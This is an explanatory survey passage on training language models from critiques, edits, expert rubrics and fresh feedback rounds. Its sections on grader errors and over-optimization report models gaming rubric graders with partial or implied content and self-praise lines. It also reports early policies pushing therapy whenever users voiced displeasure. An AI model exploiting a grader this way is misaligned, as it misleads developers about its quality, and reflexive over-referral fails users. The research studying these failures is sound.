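Revisions beat human summaries by a margin that could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. The reward model in the last row was trained on ordinary comparisons. When it was used to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, with no critiques involved, the results beat every model trained by imitation alone. Comparisons therefore improved the summaries more than critiques did here, although generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of computation. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best, but the 50.8%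 comes from a separate round of judging, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

Critiques also took about three times as long as comparisons. On average, annotators spent 61.5 seconds comparing two summaries, 182.5 seconds writing a critique and 195.5 seconds writing an ideal summary, so writing a critique took only 7% less time than writing a complete summary. The researchers gave each method the same number of examples, so an experiment with equal annotation time would have favoured comparisons even more. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, though, and a critique would probably save much more time on answers that take an hour to write.

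Scheurer and colleagues also had the model revise its summaries without any human feedback, a control missing from the later study of marked passages by CH-Wang and colleagues. Judges preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time. With a human critique the figure was 63.9%, and choosing the best of five such revisions raised it to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking the model to try again. The critique did change what the model fixed, since revisions addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with the critique and 30.8% without it.

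Some of the gain may also have come from length. Most critiques (77%) were about missing information, and choosing the longest of the five revisions beat a random choice 65% of the time. Choosing by the model's own judgment of which revision followed the critique beat a random choice only 56% of the time.

The method also requires a model that can follow a critique, which was a serious limitation at the time. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%.

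### Separate models for criticizing and editing

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human critiques and edits to train one model to criticize answers and another to edit them. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part, and the coding and science tasks required relevant qualifications. Three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences about every answer, starting with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could look up facts online but not use language models.

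Other annotators then edited the answers to address these comments. As with the HelpSteer3 votes, the team gave the editors only the three comments that agreed most, because early checks suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. The team also left out answers that most annotators had found perfect, which needed no editing, and answers they had found useless, which needed rewriting from scratch. In total, the team collected feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

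Both models started from Llama 3.3 70B. The feedback model learned to imitate the comments, and the edit model learned to produce the edited answer from the prompt, the original answer and the comments. When trained only by imitation, the edit model returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the comments identified clear faults. Wang and colleagues think this is because human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies everything still predicts most tokens correctly.

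They fixed this with a reward model trained on pairs of edits. Each pair contained a good edit and either an unchanged copy of the answer or an edit in which the annotator had ignored the comments and followed their own opinion. After reinforcement learning against this reward model, the edit model stopped copying.

In use, one model answers a prompt, the feedback model writes ten comments, and the edit model revises the answer using up to three of them. The main test was Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with automatic scoring. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 74.8, while a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. With eight first answers per prompt and many more comments on each, the Nemotron system reached 91.0, and a better model for choosing the final answer raised that to 92.7. Generating 16 answers and choosing the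 best, which took about as much computation as the 91.0 system, scored 88.5.

Human annotators saw a smaller difference. On 44 general prompts, they judged the full system's answer better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

To test whether the comments mattered, the team trained an edit model on the same edits without them and compared it with one that had seen the comments but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The model without comments scored higher on a benchmark of easy prompts (67.4 against 64.4) but lower on Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4), where it also fell slightly below the original, unedited answers. A general instruction to improve an answer may be enough for simple questions but not for hard ones, where someone has to identify the fault. Differences this small are only weak evidence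 for that explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the system to improve models' first answers. They ran it on about 22,600 prompts and trained models to produce the final edited answers directly. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8, more than twice the gain it made when the feedback and edit models revised its answers. Much of Llama's gain probably comes from imitating a better model, because Nemotron wrote all the answers that the system edited. Nemotron's own gain from the same training, from 85.0 to 88.4, is a fairer measure of what the comments, edits and selection contributed.

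### Carrying a critique back to the first answer

An obvious way to use critiques in reinforcement learning is to have the model answer, receive a critique, and answer again, with a reward for each attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) found that this often improves second answers but leaves first answers about as good as ordinary training would. Users mostly want a good first answer, and there is usually no critic to help with a second.

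The cause lies in what the training maximizes. Let $x_0$ be the prompt, $y_0$ the first answer and $c_0$ the critique. The prompt for the second attempt, $x_1$, contains all three, and the model responds with $y_1$. With two attempts, ordinary multi-turn training maximizes the expected total reward,

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,y_0) + R(x_0,y_1)\big]$$

A model can raise this total by getting better at following critiques. It writes its first answer before seeing the critique, so it still learns to write that answer only from numerical feedback. Song and colleagues point out that the objective would make just as much sense if the critique were replaced with meaningless tokens.

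Their first remedy, self-distillation, treats the model with the critique in view as a teacher for the same model without it. The second answer is usually better, so training makes it more likely as a response to the original prompt. For a group of $N$ attempts at one prompt, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)\big], \qquad A_i = R(x_0,y_1^i) - \bar r_0$$

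Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x_0)$ is the change in the parameters $\theta$ that would most increase the probability of giving the $i$-th second answer straight away. The advantage $A_i$ is the second answer's reward minus $\bar r_0$, the average reward of the group's $N$ first answers. The size of $A_i$ sets how strongly to make that change, and a negative $A_i$ reverses it.

Averaging over the first answers matters. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly subtracts the average reward of the same group of answers, which here would be the second answers. But if critiques make 95% of second answers correct, all eight answers in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time. Every reward then equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the good corrections. If a quarter of the first answers were correct, subtracting their average reward instead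 gives each correct second answer an advantage of 0.75.

Strictly, the formula should also correct for the model having written $y_1$ after seeing the critique. The correction multiplies each answer's contribution by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. Small per-token differences between answers therefore become large differences in weight. Song and colleagues left the correction out, which biases the update, but training was more stable and worked better than with any of the corrected versions they tried.

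The same framework includes training that only imitates correct second answers, much as Scheurer and colleagues imitated good revisions. This did worse than the formula above, which makes wrong second answers less likely, because under imitation they have no effect on training.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique. It maximizes

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h}-\log \pi\big(c_h \mid x_h, y_h\big)\Big]$$

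where $h$ counts the attempts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. A prompt template asks the model for a critique of $y_h$, and the sum measures how poorly it predicts the one that the critic wrote. The same parameters write the answers, so learning to recognize a fault can help the model avoid it. The method is most useful when success is rare. A model that solves 6% of puzzles needs about 17 attempts for each success, and until then a reward of zero doesn't distinguish one failure from another. Every failed attempt still comes with a critique to predict. Song and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis, but only for an idealized model early in training.

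The table shows the quality of first answers after training. The reward-only column gives results for GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The last row gives scores from 1 to 10, and the others give the share of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Multi-turn | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
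| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, adding critiques more than doubled the accuracy of reward-only training. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, critiques added only 2 to 4 points. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training problems resembled the test, since the puzzles matched closely but the MATH500 models had trained on a different collection of problems. Multi-turn training almost solved another puzzle, Binary Matrix. The same parameters write first attempts and revisions, so skill in revising can carry over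 to first attempts, but it didn't on the other puzzles.

In another test, the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the gain depended on the critiques' content and not just on having a second attempt. With multi-turn training, the change had little effect on first answers on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if critiques don't influence those answers.

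A model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all of these critiques for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about one-thirtieth as many parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore be the larger model's ability passing to the smaller one. Human critiques may also work less well because they vary more. In an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, the researchers wrote critiques that often stated what the new summary should include, and a model trained with 100 of them beat the original. A model trained with 100 critiques from hired annotators did worse than the original.

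### A hint at the point of the mistake

Cursor makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a way to use text feedback on much longer tasks, where a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Training on the reward alone therefore does little to prevent it.

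Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake. If the model called an unavailable tool, for example, the hint might be a reminder that lists the available ones. The hint changes the model's next-token probabilities, and might lower the probability of the unavailable tool from 60% to 2%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The penalty applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole run.

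This method resembles self-distillation, since the teacher is the same model with extra information. But the teacher doesn't have to produce a whole corrected run, and the training signal applies to the turn where the mistake occurred. The method therefore addresses the same credit assignment problem as step labels, and also shows the model what it should have done instead. Cursor used it to correct tool errors, coding style and how the model communicates. The company hasn't reported how much the method contributed to Composer 2.5, or whether people or models wrote the hints.

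### Edits by professional writers

Some edits reflect judgments that writers would struggle to state as rules, such as when a passage has too many metaphors. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had improved, with about eight edits in each. The writers cut clichés, ornate phrasing and needless explanation. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

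The researchers used the edits to train two models. For a reward model, they paired each edited paragraph with its original, labeled the edited version as better, and trained on the pairs and the scores together. For an editing model, they kept the writers' individual changes, and the model learned to list the weak passages, write a replacement for each, and then make the replacements.

The reward model agreed with 74.3% of the preferences in a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing, compared with 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model and 40.9% for GPT-4o when asked which text was better. The 74.3% is an average over five datasets, and one of them inflates it. The task in that dataset amounts to preferring human writing to AI writing. The reward model scored 99.8% on it, and a commercial detector of AI text scored 100%. The average over the other four datasets is 67.9%. On one of these,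 made of votes by ordinary chatbot users, the reward model did no better than chance.

The reward model's scores reflect more than whether a text came from an AI. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none.

In the final test, the editing model produced 20 versions of a draft, and nine professional writers ranked three texts: the draft, the version with the highest reward, and a random pick from the versions that scored at least as well as the draft. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one. Editing alone made little difference, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among the versions. The writers agreed with the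 reward model on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% of those where its scores differed by more than one point.

### What a score loses

Reducing text to a score can only lose information. If $T$ is a critique, $S$ a score calculated from it, and $Q$ whatever the developer wants to know about the answer, then

$$I(S;Q) \le I(T;Q)$$

where $I$ is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. "Wrong about the pigment" and "too long" might both become 2 out of 5, and nothing in the 2 indicates which fault to fix.

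How much this matters depends on $Q$. If the developer only wants to know which of two answers people prefer, a vote already contains most of the information, as the earlier analysis of HelpSteer3 suggested. Written feedback matters far more when the developer wants the model to correct a mistake it doesn't know how to avoid. Song and colleagues' test with correctness-only feedback shows how much worse a model can do without it.

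In their survey, Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much they compress written feedback. Methods that keep the whole critique in the training data compress it least, followed by methods that use critiques only to decide which answers to keep, then scores for single steps, and finally a single preference between two answers. They consider the loss of information increasingly worth accepting because AI judges can now produce preferences cheaply and in huge numbers.

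Scores also have an advantage over critiques, which each apply to only one answer. A reward model can score new answers, such as the 64 summaries in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment and the 20 edits of each draft in the test with professional writers.

Developers can sometimes use some written feedback to train a model that gives only a simple verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for the preferences in their data, following examples by two professional writers. Including these reasons in the training input raised one Llama-based reward model's accuracy from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though the test input contained no reasons. But they trained their best reward model, which was much smaller, without any reasons.

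### When the critique is wrong

Critiques are often wrong. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with hidden flaws, unassisted contractors critiqued misleading summaries, and the people who had written the summaries rejected 27% of the critiques. Training on bad critiques can put errors into a model's answers. It can also teach the model to do whatever a critic says, which Tayal and colleagues identify as the main risk of methods that show the model the critique during training. Such a model may abandon a correct answer when a user mistakenly objects to it.

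Training data often teaches edit models to act on every comment. HelpSteer3's team removed the comments that editors seemed to have ignored, so its edit model learned from examples in which the editor had acted on all the remaining comments. Its reward model then treated an unchanged answer as a failure. This stopped the edit model from copying the original answer, but the model also never learned to leave a good answer alone when a critic was mistaken.

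Bad critiques can be removed before training, as Wang and colleagues did by keeping the three that agreed most. This works when errors are scattered, but it also discards the critique of the only annotator who noticed a fault. Saunders and colleagues collected more than 41,000 judgments of whether critiques were valid and helpful, and trained their model to make such judgments itself. They still warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

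Checking the revised answer removes the need to judge the critique. In self-distillation, a wrong critique that leads to a wrong second answer produces a negative advantage, so training makes that answer less likely. This protection depends on the reward, which is reliable for a logic puzzle but much less so for an essay. Feedback modelling lacks this protection because it trains the model to predict wrong critiques as readily as right ones. Cursor has not described a separate check on its hints, and the reward for the whole run is a weak safeguard because a single turn barely affects it.

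Developers can also leave critiques out of the final model's training data, as Scheurer and colleagues did. Training only on posts and revised summaries doesn't teach the model to follow critiques, but the model can still learn errors that bad critiques introduced into the summaries.

Tayal and colleagues recommend building models specifically to give feedback, with training that rewards them for locating errors and avoiding overconfidence. They cite CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, as one example of a dedicated critic that does better than a general model. To address deliberately harmful feedback, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads, they propose recording the source of each piece of text so that the agent can decide how much to trust it. This would not catch an honest annotator's mistakes.

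## Expert-written grading criteria

A rubric is an expert's list of what a good answer to a prompt should contain or avoid. A language model, the grader, checks each new answer against the list, so the expert doesn't have to read the answers. The same rubric can be reused for many rounds because it applies to every answer to the prompt, whereas a critique applies to one answer and annotators have to write new ones when the model's answers change.

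*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that reused expert-curated criteria to grade many answers. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. Training made five passes through the prompts and sampled eight answers to each prompt in each pass. The grader therefore used about 2,400 criteria to produce some 95,000 verdicts, at a cost of about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third and then fell, so further reuse stopped helping in this run.

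### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion should test one thing and be clear enough for a yes-or-no verdict. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also require it to make sense on its own, because their grader sees only the answer and one criterion at a time. Each criterion carries a number of points, which is negative for things the answer should avoid. If criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points, and $s_k$ is 1 when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ fits its description and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

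$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the highest possible total, so a perfect answer scores 1. Some developers count a negative result as 0.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and a physician writes four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care urgently | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
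| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | -8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 12/20 = 0.6 |

Answer A gives only the most important advice and answer B leaves it out, yet they get the same score. Answer C scores highest, even though it includes aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. An answer like C without the aspirin would score 1, but if the model has produced only these three answers, training makes C more likely.

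The grader can instead read the whole list and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This lets it treat the aspirin as decisive, but the rating doesn't show how it weighed the criteria.

### HealthBench

The best-documented set of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it. Tkachenko and colleagues cite it as a dataset that required hundreds of physicians. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

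OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, not to train them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does the Citation Matter?* to test the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, a difference that a single overall rating would have hidden. Other researchers have since trained models on some of the HealthBench prompts and tested them on the rest.

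OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, researchers compared a model grader with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts and found agreement values of 0.844 and 0.808. None of these checks used answers from a model trained to satisfy the grader.

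### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. A grader gave each answer a single rating, with or without a rubric to consult.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer to consult | 31.7% |
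| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with physician-written rubrics scored 10.9 points higher than training with ratings made without a rubric, but a reference answer alone produced 7.8 points of that gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the grader what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. The test also uses HealthBench's own criteria, which probably favours training on rubrics of the same kind.

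The 1.1-point lead of the model-written rubrics based on reference answers is too small to mean much. Still, if an expert has already written a good answer, a model may be able to derive useful criteria from it. Experiments with the model-written rubrics suggest that the exact point values matter little, since removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found more of an advantage for human-written rubrics. They trained a similar model on 1,500 general prompts with 15,528 criteria, and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics problems with 33,554 criteria. Human-written rubrics beat those written by OpenAI's o3-mini on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, the win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics and 39.5% with model-written ones. After a correction for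 length, the rates were 28.0% and 28.2%, neither above the untrained model's 28.2%. The human-written criteria seem to have led on that test because they encouraged longer answers.

Rubrics had little advantage over comparisons in the closest available test. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 7,500 chat prompts. Averaged over six measures, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.11 with rubrics, 39.94 with rewards based on beating a reference answer, and 35.79 with plain ratings. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67.08, 66.97 and 62.99. Models wrote the rubrics and made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how expert criteria would compare with human preferences.

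### Experts as editors

Physicians can also correct a model's draft instead of writing criteria from scratch. For *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft 7 to 20 criteria for each of 7,034 medical questions. Then 111 physicians corrected the drafts, and two of them had to approve each list. About three-quarters of the lists passed in the first round of review. The physicians spent 632 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per question. That is very little time for two people to read two answers and check a list of criteria, so some reviews were probably cursory.

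Training on this data raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. The gain reflects GPT-5.1's drafts as well as the physicians' corrections. The team then worked with physicians to condense the criteria into 119 reusable principles. One principle is to state the limits of online advice and avoid a definite diagnosis when a case needs an in-person examination. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write criteria for 16,872 new questions that the physicians had not seen.

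Without such help, models don't reliably write the criteria an expert would. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a substantial gap between human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), generated rubrics capture some of the general intent but miss the fine clinical detail.

Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 refine its own rubrics over two rounds, using example answers from a strong and a weak model. They then ranked eight models' answers to each HealthBench prompt twice, once by these rubrics and once by the physicians'. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Still, training on the generated rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria by 20.5% relative to its starting score. A rubric can evidently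 be too imprecise to rank good models and still help improve a weaker one.

### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a model in training exploits its grader's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models checked the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had started marking as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models judged unmet.

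On medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the cheap grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Before training, the cheap grader had agreed with the majority of the three models on 82.9% of medical criteria. But training reinforces whatever earns credit, including text the grader credits by mistake, so grading errors that are uncommon in ordinary answers can make up most of the apparent progress.

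The grader's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required content, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Rezaei and colleagues cite a cruder example from earlier work, in which self-praise in answers, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", often misled the grader.

### Missing criteria and points that offset each other

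Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can't penalize a fault that none of them covers. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from before and after training. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

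The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could ramble or mislead. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem. The training rubrics came from an automated collection. Experts might leave fewer gaps, since HealthBench's expert-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid.

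*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. After rubric training on medical prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician criteria, about whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the separate criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because shortening the answers by 42% left the second score where it was.

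The researchers address this by grouping criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in the group. For the feverish baby, one group could require urgent care and no aspirin, for 18 points, and another could require the warning signs and the thermometer advice, for 10. Answer A would then score 18/28, or 0.64, while B and C would score 0.36. But the scores depend on how the criteria are grouped. If urgent care shared a group with the warning signs, answer A would get no points for its most important advice.

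Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. This method reached 36.8 on the separate criteria, still far below the untrained model, so adding up points is probably only part of the problem. The damage also depends on the subject. AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but almost always preferred the trained one in creative writing.

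### Revising the criteria

A fixed rubric covers the faults its writer expected, but training can produce others. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria as the model changes. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. They then use another model to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into new criteria, while keeping the human-written ones. In their example, a chemistry rubric gives full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky, even if the answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. A new criterion could reward answers that leave out such remarks.

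Compared with fixed human-written rubrics, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, and from 28.0% to 30.4% after the correction for length. The score on expert problems rose from 39.2 to 41.5. The researchers also prove a bound on the harm from missing criteria, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of written and unwritten ones:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\;\|w_I\|_1$$

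Here $g_U$ and $g_R$ are the directions in which the true reward and the written rubric would move the model's parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total absolute weight of the unwritten criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the answers' probabilities are to the parameters. Adding a criterion that belongs in the true reward lowers the bound, but the proof doesn't cover the damage from adding a wrong one.

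Other methods intervene at different points. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria during training while preserving the original rubric's intent. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubric defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but it can't supply a missing one.

In most of these methods, models revise the rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result, and some evidence suggests that this changes the standard. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, a rubric that people had revised was generally stricter than the versions three models wrote. But to catch new faults, experts have to read the current model's answers, so they repeat some of the work that rubrics were meant to save.

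## Repeated rounds of paid annotation and training

A reward model learns from answers that the policy gave before training. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones people judged, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose longer answers usually won the first comparisons because they contained more information. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training will then make answers longer. Eventually the extra words add nothing, but the annotators never saw answers that long, so the data can't correct the mistake.

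More comparisons of the original answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. Its method adjusts the reward model to the current policy without new labels, which led to a higher final reward than ordinary training. But adjusting old data cannot show what people think of a kind of answer they have never seen.

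For that, the developer needs on-policy feedback, meaning feedback on outputs of the current model or a very recent version. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means that each update uses outputs of the latest policy. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use it more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models.

### The over-optimization curve

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of a model's answers at many points in training, which would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimized policies against the smaller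 models, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. The curve's shape depended on the method. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy gives $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. For that method and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

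where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data, and this $\beta$ isn't the weight of the drift penalty. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 2$ and lose its entire gain by $d = 4$. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000.

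Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

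They attribute the shortfall to two main causes. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of every apparent gain is spurious, but true quality still rises, so noise doesn't explain the fall after the peak. They blame that fall mainly on the second cause, the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Fresh feedback should therefore help prevent the fall but not remove the loss from noise.

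Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and gets half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses information theory to derive a different formula, which treats optimization as choosing among random draws using noisy comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and beat the alternatives tested.

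For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy too highly. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the researchers attribute to over-optimizing for harmlessness.

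### What extra rounds should gain

The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the benefit of fresh feedback. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Each round adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, so the total is

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The peak also moves $k$ times as far out.

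This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Since $\beta$ depends on the amount of data, keeping it constant implies that each new reward model is as good as the first. A developer who divides a fixed number of labels among more rounds may not get the full benefit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

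Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in a similar simulation. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first, which is good evidence that fresher data helped even without more of it.

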